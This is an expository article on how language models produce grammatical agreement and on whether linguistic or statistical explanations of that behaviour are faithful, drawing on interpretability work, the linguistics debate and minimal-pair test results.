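# Linguistic and Statistical Explanations of Language Model Behaviour, and When an Explanation Is Faithful

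## What a prediction is and what a faithful explanation of it would be

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is the model's unit of text, either a word or part of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers one token at a time. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The resulting sentences are nearly always grammatical, although nobody writes rules of grammar into the network.

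Researchers explain this in two ways. One explanation is that the model's predictions depend on grammatical categories and relations, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. The other is that they reproduce patterns of words that occur together in the training text. Both explanations can fit the model's output on every sentence tested so far and still imply different outputs for the next one, so it matters which is true of the model as well as which fits its output.

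### How a transformer arrives at a probability

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole text into a product of next-token predictions, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. For the three words "The keys are" it gives:

$$P(\text{The keys are})=P(\text{The})\times P(\text{keys}\mid\text{The})\times P(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys})$$

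The network supplies the factors on the right. After "The keys to the cabinet", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "are", "is", "were", "in" and "and". Grammar rules out few of these ("in the hall" would be a fine continuation), so studies of agreement usually compare just two probabilities, P(are) and P(is). Saying that a model "prefers" "are" means only that P(are) is larger than P(is).

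Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a set of parts that all add to a shared running total. Each token position has its own total, a fixed-length vector called the residual stream.

The total begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs and whatever words surround it. Many models also add information about position at this stage. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the embedding already supports guesses from common two-word patterns, such as "pie" after "apple".

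A stack of layers then updates the total, and each layer has two components. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a set of weights over the current position and all earlier ones, which sum to one, and adds to the current total a weighted mixture of (linearly transformed) vectors from those positions. The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers just after the nonlinear function are the MLP's neurons, and each active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the total, scaled by how active it is. Written out for layer $\ell$, and leaving aside a normalising step:

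$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

After the last layer, another matrix turns the total at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one. For a choice between two verbs this has a convenient consequence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})}=z_{\text{are}}-z_{\text{is}}=\sum_c c\cdot(u_{\text{are}}-u_{\text{is}})$$

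Here $z$ is a logit, $u$ is a token's column in the last matrix, and $c$ runs over everything added at the final position, which is the embedding and the output of every head and MLP. The model's preference for "are" is therefore a sum to which each part contributes a definite amount. That amount includes only the part's direct effect. A head in an early layer may also affect the preference through later parts that use its output.

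In the example, the model predicts the verb from the total at the position of "cabinet". The embedding there contains no information about "keys", so any effect "keys" has on the prediction must come through attention.

### Three rules that give a verb

What might a model do to get from "The keys to the cabinet" to "are"? Three candidates cover most of the ground.

The simplest is a bigram rule, which predicts whatever most often follows "cabinet" in the training text. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and a bigram is a sequence of two. A model could follow this rule using only its embeddings and MLPs, without attending to other words. In most English text, the more common verb after "cabinet" will be "is", so the rule gives the wrong verb here. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's.

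A second candidate is a rule with gaps: after "keys" and any three words, predict "are". An attention head that always attends to the position three back from the current one could supply the information this rule needs. The third candidate is the grammatical rule that a verb agrees in number with its subject, wherever the subject is. This rule also needs attention, but to a position that varies with the sentence's structure.

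| Beginning of the sentence | Bigram rule | Rule with gaps | Grammatical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | is | are | are |
| The keys to the old cabinet | is | no answer | are |
| The hinges on the cabinet | is | no answer | are |
| The man with the keys to the cabinet | is | are | is |

On the original sentence the rule with gaps and the grammatical rule cannot be told apart. One extra word, or a noun other than "keys", leaves the rule with gaps silent. In the last row it gives a definite answer and the answer is wrong, because "keys" stands at the right distance but is no longer the subject. (The bigram rule gets that row right, by luck.)

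A common test for agreement changes only the subject. *Learning from Context* (2026) does this with "The key near the cabinets is still here", where replacing "key" with "keys" should change the preferred verb to "are". A model that switches verbs is not following the bigram rule, since the word before the verb is "cabinets" in both sentences. It might still be following two rules with gaps, one for "key" and one for "keys".

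The statistical side can make the same reply whenever the rule with gaps fails on a new noun or a new distance, by adding another rule to the list. A long enough list will match the grammatical rule on any finite set of sentences. But it needs an entry for every combination of noun and distance, plus longer entries for cases like "the man with the keys", and it can't handle a noun that has no entry.

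### What makes an explanation linguistic

Surface statistics are frequencies and co-occurrences of words or word sequences, stated without grammatical categories. A linguistic explanation uses grammatical categories and relations, such as subject, number or clause. The bigram rule and the rule with gaps refer only to particular words and distances, so they belong to surface statistics. The rule of agreement with the subject is linguistic.

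Word classes make it harder to separate statistical explanations from grammatical ones. "Keys", "hinges" and "dogs" all appear after "these" and "many" and before "are", while "key", "hinge" and "dog" appear after "this" and "every" and before "is". A procedure with no built-in grammar can sort words by their neighbours into classes that closely match plural and singular nouns. Students of child language call this distributional bootstrapping, and *Collocational bootstrapping* (Hobbs and McCoy, 2026) traces the idea as far back as 1980. Because these classes are derived statistically but closely match grammatical ones, it is unclear whether a rule that uses them is statistical or grammatical.

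The definitions above classify a rule by what it mentions, not by where it came from. If a model gives "are" because "keys" belongs to a class that behaves as plural nouns do, the rule is about number and the explanation is linguistic. A sceptic can object that a class is only a list of words, so the rule is just many facts about individual nouns. Testing the model on noun-verb pairs missing from the training text can settle this. Hobbs and McCoy trained small transformers on artificial sentences with forty nouns and forty verbs, each in a singular and a plural form, and for every verb they kept ten of the nouns from ever appearing with it. When the other pairings were varied enough, the models still gave the right verb form for the missing pairs, which a class would cover but a list of pairs seen in training would not.

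Agreement depends on the subject as well as on number. Hobbs and McCoy contrast AGREE-SUBJECT, the correct rule, with AGREE-RECENT, under which a verb agrees with the closest preceding noun. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) call the second rule "n-gram-like" in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, which uses "The keys to the cabinet are here" as a test item. The rule does act like a bigram rule on that sentence. But it refers to nouns and number, so it also applies to nouns that never preceded "is" or "are" in training, which no bigram count does. It is better to say which categories a rule uses (here number, but not subject) than to label it either linguistic or statistical.

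### Faithful and merely convincing

An English speaker would say that "are" is right because "keys" is the subject and is plural. That immediately sounds right as an explanation of what a model did, but it would sound equally right if the model's version of the rule did not cover every case.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Neither guarantees the other, as Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) show with two extreme cases in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Reasons collected from people and presented as the model's would be entirely plausible but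 would have nothing to do with the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judges cannot test faithfulness. If the judges already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Tests should not rely on correct answers either, because a method should explain the model's errors as well as its successes. If the model wrongly continues the example with "is", that prediction also needs explaining, and "the subject is plural" does not explain it.

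An explanation's usefulness is also a poor guide to its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights show nothing about how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility as a third quality, separate from the other two.

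Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of what it means for an explanation to match the model's process. Instead, they identified three assumptions that existing tests rely on, without vouching for them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which is the basis for explanations that highlight words.

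The assumption about two models is the most doubtful and the most directly relevant to the three rules. Lyu and colleagues reject it because sorting algorithms can return the same ordered list by quite different steps. Similarly, a model that uses the rule with gaps and a model that uses the grammatical rule make the same predictions by different steps on sentences that all have the form "The keys to the (noun)".

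Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations, layer by layer, over a given set of inputs. "The verb agrees with its subject" cannot be assessed for explanatory faithfulness because it has no intermediate steps. Someone must first spell it out as a procedure: the model finds the subject, extracts its number, carries that to the position before the verb, and raises the logit of the matching form. Each step is then a claim about the network's internals that could be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the algorithm it uses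 to do so. In those terms, the grammatical rule describes what the model computes, while explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm.

No explanation is likely to pass such a test on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means the two must diverge on some inputs. Critics who look for a counterexample will therefore find one, and can call every method unfaithful without helping anyone choose between them. The argument doesn't apply to a complete printout of the model's weights, but only explanations simpler than the model are worth having. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree, either by model and task or by region of the input. For example, the grammatical rule might be a faithful account of what a model does when one short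 phrase separates subject and verb, but a poor account when three phrases do. They leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much is enough. Lyu and colleagues surveyed more than 110 explanation methods and found that faithfulness still had no agreed formal definition and that evaluation results often conflicted.

### One output, a disposition and a history

"Why did the model write 'are'?" can be a question about three different things.

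The question may be about a single output on a single input, and Lyu and colleagues call an answer to that a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model's general disposition, here what it does with subjects and verbs across sentences. Barez and colleagues find the same division in research on circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. Some studies trace a circuit for a single query, while others look for one that reproduces a capability over a whole set of queries. The question may also be about how training produced the disposition. *ExPLAIND* (2025) observes that recent work tends to attribute behaviour to the model's components, its training data or the course of training, and mostly studies these separately.

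The local explanation of a prediction can differ from the global one. Linguists have printed variants of the cabinet sentence for decades, so a model might have memorised it and still track the subject in sentences that weren't in its training data. Memory would then explain its prediction for the cabinet sentence, even though grammar explains its behaviour in general. Beckmann and Queloz think a mixture of crude and sophisticated mechanisms is normal in these models.

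A model's disposition can also change during training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starts for each size. At first the models gave "is", the more frequent word, a higher probability than "are" in virtually every sentence. Between roughly steps 128 and 512, the choice came to depend on the noun just before the verb, so accuracy rose for plural subjects followed by a plural noun but not for those followed by a singular one, as in the cabinet sentence. Accuracy then improved in all conditions. These are observations of output, and Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models relied strictly on n-grams in the middle phase. Still, the description "the model follows the nearest noun" could be accurate at one training step and false a few thousand steps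 later.

The distinction between disposition and history removes one apparent conflict between the two kinds of explanation, as Hobbs and McCoy's experiment shows. In their training sentences all the nouns had the same number, as in "the singers by the dancers sing", so AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT fitted every example equally well. They varied how predictable each verb's subject was. The probability of a verb's r-th most frequent subject was proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, so at $\alpha=0$ all its permitted subjects were equally common and at high $\alpha$ one dominated. In the test sentences, such as "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", the two rules gave different verb forms, and the nouns had never appeared alongside the verb in training.

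With low $\alpha$, the models failed when the other nouns differed in number from the subject. With high $\alpha$, they failed on unfamiliar noun-verb pairs. Near $\alpha=1.4$, they were almost perfect on sentences that combined both difficulties. Hobbs and McCoy suggest that moderately predictable pairs make it clear which noun the verb goes with, but vary enough to stop the model from simply memorising them. The same subject-verb pairings were available at every finite value of $\alpha$, and only their relative frequencies differed. That statistical difference decided whether the models came to follow the subject, which appears to be a grammatical disposition.

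The qualification "on the face of it" is needed because the artificial language is so small. In its four sentence patterns, the subject is always the only noun that doesn't directly follow "by the" or "near the", so accuracy can't show whether the models' computation fits the grammatical description or this simpler one. The experiment does establish that learning from co-occurrence is not evidence against a grammatical rule in the finished model.

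The reverse combination is also possible. "Cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are" in most English text because writers make their verbs agree with their subjects. A model that had learned only that bigram would have a purely statistical disposition, but English grammar would be part of the explanation of how the model acquired it.

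## The arguments for linguistic and for statistical explanations

The dispute over whether statistics of word use can account for grammar is older than language models. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky contrasted two strings, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky argued that any statistical model would rule out both equally, although only the first is grammatical. Generative linguistics, which grew out of that argument, treats a grammar as formal rules over structured symbols and holds that people are born with part of it. Usage-based linguists hold instead that rule-like behaviour emerges from the statistics of language use.

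Futrell and Mahowald (2026) brought the dispute to language models in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries from both schools. Much of the exchange concerns what models reveal about human language. That question is separate from what explains a model's own output, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

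### What a grammatical description offers

Futrell and Mahowald defend the use of grammatical terms with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, an abstraction that allows simple predictions from coarse information. Dennett imagined aliens who predict human behaviour perfectly from atomic physics but have no concept of belief or desire. They could predict that someone will walk to a coffee shop, but they would need an enormous amount of computation and would miss that the person wants coffee. Similarly, a record of every multiplication that leads a model to produce "are" would be accurate, but the explanation "the subject is plural" is much shorter and applies to an unlimited number of sentences.

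Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, put this into mathematical form. Suppose a word $w$ can follow a context $C$ only if the context has some grammatical property $X$. Then:

$$P(w\mid C)=P(w\mid X,C)\,P(X\mid C)+P(w\mid \neg X,C)\,P(\neg X\mid C)\approx P(w\mid X,C)\,P(X\mid C)$$

Their example is "The old man the walls", where "man" is the verb. "The walls" can follow only on that reading. In "The old manned the walls", "manned" can only be a verb. "The walls" is about equally likely after "man" and "manned" when both are read as verbs, so any difference in its probability between the two sentences must come from $P(X\mid C)$, the probability, given the opening, that the verb has already appeared. If a model's predictions treat "man" as a verb with probability 1/20 and "manned" as a verb with probability 1, "the walls" should be one-twentieth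 as probable after "man" as after "manned".

The equation only splits a probability into two cases, so it would hold for any property. A language model assigns probabilities to strings, and the linguist adds $X$. If the predictions come true, the model's outputs vary as they would if it estimated $X$, but a mechanism with no internal counterpart of $X$ might produce the same variation.

The philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman raise a related objection in their commentary, asking whether real patterns are in the language or in the head. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs have the same problem. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably no one thing in the head corresponds to the belief, yet the concept of belief still predicts what they do. This is a good defence of grammar as an account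 of behaviour, but it doesn't require the match with internal steps that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, so someone could accept the defence and still not know how the model produces "are".

A grammatical explanation should also predict what a model does with new sentences. In their commentary *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English*, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson (2026) report a counterexample from tests of leading 2024 models on gender agreement inside Icelandic noun phrases. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model reached 57% accuracy, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Futrell and Mahowald answer that it would be very surprising if general-purpose learners could master English but no typologically different language, even in principle. That may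 be so, but their answer concerns what models can learn, and the speakers' rule is still the wrong explanation of what these models did with Icelandic. Anyone who explains a model grammatically therefore has to justify the explanation for each construction and language.

The remaining argument for grammatical terms is that researchers can check them against causes inside the model. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) contrasts older language software, which represented grammar explicitly in tree diagrams, with neural networks, where any grammar is implicit and researchers have to find it. Futrell and Mahowald imagine an ideal discovery, a single neuron that is positive exactly when one word c-commands another. C-command is a relation between positions in a sentence's tree that many syntactic rules refer to. They add that no experiment would ever give such a clean result.

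Real findings are messier. Researchers looking for subjecthood inside BERT, an older Google model, found that it came in degrees, and that the subjects of passive and intransitive verbs were less subject-like than those of active transitive verbs. The philosopher Raphaël Millière hopes that interventions will show which algorithms models use for such tasks. Futrell and Mahowald share this hope but doubt that the answers will be tidy.

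### What training rewards

The case for statistical explanations starts from how models learn. Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to make the next token of existing text more probable, and grammatical subjects and number are not part of that objective. Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, conclude that models are probabilistic analysers of "flattened" strings. They see nothing new in this, since the mathematician Andrei Markov published a probabilistic analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. They argue that human language rests on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures, and that models build no hierarchical structures that determine meaning.

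Futrell and Mahowald call reasoning of this kind the String Statistics Strawman and set it out in four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov's, are statistical models trained on surface strings.
3. Surface string statistics are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

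They object that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system trained on strings may represent more than strings. People, for example, learn language from sound and end up with more than acoustic patterns. A probabilistic system can also be hierarchical. A probabilistic context-free grammar builds sentences out of nested phrases and attaches a probability to every rule.

Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, explains why prediction might lead to structure. Imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared, and writes both possibilities into one formula:

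$$F(r,\alpha)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

Fitting $\alpha$ to measurements is a way to choose between the theories. A value near 0 means the inverse-square law is right. Piantadosi thinks training does something similar over a huge space of possible theories, and arrives at hidden grammatical structure because that structure improves prediction. The resulting theory is very hard to read from the model's billions of weights.

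The analogy makes it credible that a model learns grammar, but doesn't show that it does. The physicist's formula contained two candidates, while a network's weights can express a grammar and countless approximations to it. If two mechanisms predict the training text equally well, the training objective gives no reason to expect one over the other. Today's assistants are also trained further on human feedback and on tasks, but the rewards used in that training aren't defined in terms of grammatical subjects either.

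The best-known label for the statistical view is "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data according to how the forms combine, without reference to meaning. Bender and Alex Hanna later wrote that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent", a claim that Lupyan (2025) quotes and rejects in *Large language models have learned to use language*. Agreement is a matter of form, so a model without understanding or intent could still compute grammatical number.

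The stitching half of the claim is relevant to agreement. Piantadosi's evidence against it is a story that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 about ants sinking an aircraft carrier. Apart from its stock opening, the story matched nothing in a web search. Novelty by itself proves little, since even a bigram model produces sentences that nobody has written. The story's reuse of an ant's name, Alex, from dozens of words earlier is stronger evidence, because a model limited to the last few words could not carry the name that far.

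Frequency effects seem to support statistical explanations more directly, but they show only that word frequency affects a model's output and leave open whether grammar does too. In GPT-2, a model from 2019, the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" has a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical string is 64 times as probable because its words are more common. A statistical learner would behave like this, but Futrell and Mahowald point out that word frequency also affects people's reaction times, comprehension and even judgements of grammaticality.

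The linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir still think networks differ from people, because people have an error-free competence underneath their errors and networks do not. Futrell and Mahowald answer that nobody observes competence in people either. Linguists infer it from what people do, and could make the same inference about a network.

A frequency effect in a model is more informative when people don't show the same effect. *No usage-based linguistics without language use* (Bunzeck, Zarrieß, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between a computational model and children learning Finnish and Polish. The children heard second-person singular verbs very often, yet produced the first-person singular earlier and more accurately. The model followed the frequencies in its input and produced the second person well before the first.

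### Which explanation is simpler

Another argument for statistical explanations is that counting words is a simpler process than applying a grammar, so it should be the default explanation until evidence rules it out. Counting is a simple kind of process, but a table of counts may have millions of entries, while a grammar is small and assumes more. The argument therefore needs to specify how simplicity is measured.

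Piantadosi points to one. Finding the parameters that make data most probable is the same as finding those that give the data the shortest description. The same standard can rank explanations of a model. If $H$ is an explanation and $D$ a record of the model's choices, the total cost in bits is

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

where the first term is the length of the explanation and the second is the length of the corrections it needs.

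If there are 1,000 nouns and ten possible distances between subject and verb (invented numbers), a list of rules with gaps needs one bit, singular or plural, for each combination, or 10,000 bits. The grammatical rule needs one bit per noun, or 1,000 bits, plus a procedure for finding the subject, so it is shorter if the procedure takes fewer than 9,000 bits. With only twenty nouns, the list takes 200 bits and the procedure would have to take fewer than 180, which is hardly possible. The grammatical rule therefore becomes simpler than the list as the range of sentences grows.

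Corrections count too, because the thing to be explained is the model, including its mistakes. In results for GPT-2 that Futrell and Mahowald plot, the right verb was always the more probable one after plural subjects, but in only 79% of cases after singular subjects. For each singular sentence, the rule "the verb agrees with the subject" leaves

$$-0.79\log_2 0.79-0.21\log_2 0.21\approx 0.74$$

bits to be supplied by corrections, against one bit for a choice between two verbs with no rule at all. That is a saving of only a quarter. A longer explanation, perhaps one that also mentions attractors, could earn back its extra length.

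Description length has limits as a guide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Length also depends on which terms can be used without being defined. Piantadosi cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that simplicity always rests on some convention, and asks why "merge", an operation that joins two elements and that Chomsky regards as minimal, should count as simpler than the algorithm that trains neural networks. Similarly, a linguist who may use the word "subject" can describe agreement in one line, but would need many pages if they first had to define "subject" by word positions.

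A rule that is simple for a linguist to state may not be simple for a network to learn. For example, the rule that a verb is plural if an odd number of plural nouns come before it is about as short as the real rule, but adding any one plural noun reverses the answer. Futrell and Mahowald report that transformers can represent functions of this sort but rarely learn them in training, since a slight change in the weights destroys them. They also report that networks with more than enough parameters to memorise their training data often generalise better than smaller ones, so having room for a huge table is not evidence that a model uses one. An argument from simplicity would have to show by experiment that networks learn word counts more easily than agreement.

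### Whether models explain human language

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a different complaint in the *New York Times* in 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language has rules unlike those of any human language, for example that a marker must stand exactly four tokens from the verb. On their view, a theory of language has to explain why people don't speak such languages, and a learner that learns both kinds equally well can't do that. Piantadosi quotes Chomsky's comparison with a physicist whose whole theory is "Anything goes."

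Piantadosi replies that a trained model is no longer "anything goes", because it carries out one specific computation. Even before training, networks that are equally powerful in principle differ in how well they learn language, so researchers can test each as a hypothesis. Futrell and Mahowald add that in a 2024 study they co-authored, models learned English faster than any of its "impossible" variants. Bowers and Mitchell (2026), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, counter that the models learned several variants almost as easily, and that the hardest consisted of randomly shuffled words, with no structure to learn. These descriptions are compatible, but the two sides disagree about how much a small difference in difficulty matters.

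Even if Chomsky and his co-authors are right about all this, their claim does not support a statistical explanation of "are", because it is about the range of languages a model could learn. A network that could have learned the four-token rule may still have learned agreement with the subject, since English text follows the agreement rule.

### Abstractions that emerge from use

Some linguists reject the choice between grammar and statistics. In usage-based theories, abstractions build up from many particular uses. Exemplar theories go further and claim that speakers store individual utterances and handle new ones by analogy, with no independent category such as NOUN. Ambridge (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption*, calls language models an existence proof that a learner can acquire grammar this way. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) adds the historical argument that models detect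 the same frequency patterns that created human grammar.

Ambridge takes from a 1979 paper by Steven Pinker the objection that such learners would overgeneralise. For example, they might generalise from "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits" to "must rabbits". A transformer can avoid this because attention gives "fish" a different vector after "must" than after "eat". The similarity between "fish" and "rabbits" as food need not extend to "fish" as a verb.

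Ambridge says that models do not build abstract categories "except in the most distributed, emergent sense". That exception matters a lot, because a category learned from use is still a category. The existence proof shows that nobody has to supply categories in advance, but it doesn't show whether the trained model has them. If the model relies on analogy instead, it should do best on new sentences that resemble old ones, whereas a category should cover all its members about equally well.

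*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) also takes a middle position, but starts from generative linguistics. McCoy and colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that all obeyed one generative theory of syllable structure. The network could then learn a new language of that kind from 100 examples, where a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but only with far more data. McCoy suggests that the system is discrete at an abstract level and gradient at the level of the network, and that both descriptions can be right. The discrete description is less accurate, though. It is an idealisation with known errors, since it rules out languages that the network can learn with difficulty.

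Futrell and Mahowald agree that models could have learned generative machinery, and would count that as a striking victory for generative linguistics. Until someone demonstrates it, they give more credit to the distributional tradition that models came from. Bunzeck and colleagues, who take a usage-based approach, do not accept this credit for their own approach, because they hold that using language means acting in a social world, which text prediction leaves out.

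### Variables that no grammar names

It is also possible that neither vocabulary fits. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of image recognition that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. Futrell and Mahowald quote the remark as an example of pessimism about explaining any complex behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. They treat the idea that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise as a conjecture, which they name the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They consider the search for mechanisms hopeless without this principle.

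Such a variable might be a quantity inside a model that rises with plural subjects, but also with words like "team", animate nouns, and verbs that usually have plural subjects. It would help to predict "are" but would match no term in any grammar. Piantadosi describes models as storing syntactic and semantic properties of words together and predicting from the mixture, which makes such a variable plausible.

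Futrell and Mahowald reply that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or a model, must in practice use linguistic concepts or reinvent them. The imagined variable suggests that reinventing them might sometimes be better. Researchers could define such a variable by what raises and lowers it and by its effect on the output, much as physicists characterise particles they can't see. Hinton's pessimism is justified only if no manageable number of such variables would be enough, which is a stronger claim. English agreement is a poor example for his view, because one variable with two values predicts most of GPT-2's choices.

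## Tests of behaviour on controlled sentences

To find out which rule a model's output fits, researchers need sentences on which the candidate rules give different answers. Ordinary text contains few of these because most sentences are grammatically simple. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is therefore a poor test of grammar. Marvin and Linzen (2018) point out in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that perplexity mainly rewards a model for predicting common word combinations and plausible meanings. They cite a comparison in which the model with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult cases of grammatical agreement.

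### The minimal-pair method

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, usually one grammatical and one not. In the simplest agreement test, a researcher gives the model "The key to the cabinets" and compares P(is) with P(are). The model gets the item right if P(is) is larger. Both verbs follow the same words, so a difference in context can't explain the result. But the model might give "is" a higher probability because it is more common, so the researcher also needs items with plural subjects.

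The full design has four openings: "the key to the cabinet", "the key to the cabinets", "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets". A model that always prefers "is" gets the first two right. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the first and last right, and a model that guesses gets half right on average. All three can score 50% overall, so only the scores for the separate openings can distinguish them.

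*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses "The key to the cabinets" to test whether a model makes the verb agree with the subject ("is") or with the nearest noun ("are"). But a model that ignored sentence structure and made the verb agree with the first noun would also choose "is". Marvin and Linzen therefore included sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first noun is not the subject of the last verb.

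Some studies compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead of single words. If $c$ is the shared opening, $v^+$ and $v^-$ the right and wrong verbs, and $r$ the rest of the sentence, then

$$\log\frac{P(s^+)}{P(s^-)}=\log\frac{P(v^+\mid c)}{P(v^-\mid c)}+\log\frac{P(r\mid c,v^+)}{P(r\mid c,v^-)}$$

The first term is the original test. The second depends on how well the remaining words fit each verb, and it can reverse the result. Comparing whole sentences also works when they differ early on, as in "No students have ever lived here" and the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here". Marvin and Linzen's network gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in only 40% of such pairs. It did seem to distinguish the two at the word "ever", but the ungrammatical sentence scored higher overall because of its other words.

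### From Wikipedia sentences to templates

Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg introduced this way of testing language models in 2016. They took English sentences from Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural. They tested an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) report in *MultiBLiMP 1.0* that models of the time struggled as the subject and verb moved further apart and other nouns (attractors) came between them. By 2019 BERT was nearly perfect on the same task, even with several attractors, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

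Sentences from real text contain clues other than grammar. In "the dogs in the garden bark", a model could choose "bark" over "barks" because the verb's meaning fits "dogs" better than "garden". Kristina Gulordava and colleagues (2018) removed such clues by replacing the content words with random words of the same category. Their LSTM's accuracy in English was 81% on the original sentences and 74% on the nonsensical ones. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) takes success on nonsensical sentences as a sign that networks extract fairly abstract syntactic rules, although nobody designed them to favour structure over word order.

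Marvin and Linzen instead used templates to build about 350,000 sentence pairs, with equal numbers of each configuration. They trained an LSTM and a 5-gram model on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia and asked people online to choose between the same sentences, a task on which chance accuracy is 50%.

| Position of the verb | Example | LSTM | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | The author laughs | 94% | 79% | 96% |
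| In a clause after "knew" | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99% | 79% | 93% |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57% | 50% | 85% |
| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50% | 50% | 85% |

The 5-gram model scored only 79% on the easy sentences because some of the noun-verb pairs never occurred in its training text. For those pairs, it fell back on whichever verb form was more frequent. The LSTM did much better on the easy sentences, so it had generalised beyond the pairs it had seen. On the harder sentences, the LSTM was barely better than the 5-gram model.

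However, its 50% accuracy on object relative clauses did not come from guessing. Marvin and Linzen broke down the results for sentences with a person as subject, and the accuracies show a clear pattern. The third column gives the accuracies expected from a hypothetical model that picks the singular verb in a third of sentences, matches the verb to the nearest noun in another third, and guesses in the rest.

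| Opening | LSTM | Imaginary mixture | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| The author that the ministers like | 51% | 50% | 90% |
| The authors that the minister likes | 18% | 17% | 77% |
| The authors that the ministers like | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The mixture fits every figure to within about a point without using the subject. Marvin and Linzen also attribute the errors to the nearer noun and to a default preference for singular verbs. But the mixture has two adjustable proportions and only four numbers to fit. Nothing here shows that the network contains three separate procedures, so the mixture is behaviourally faithful at best.

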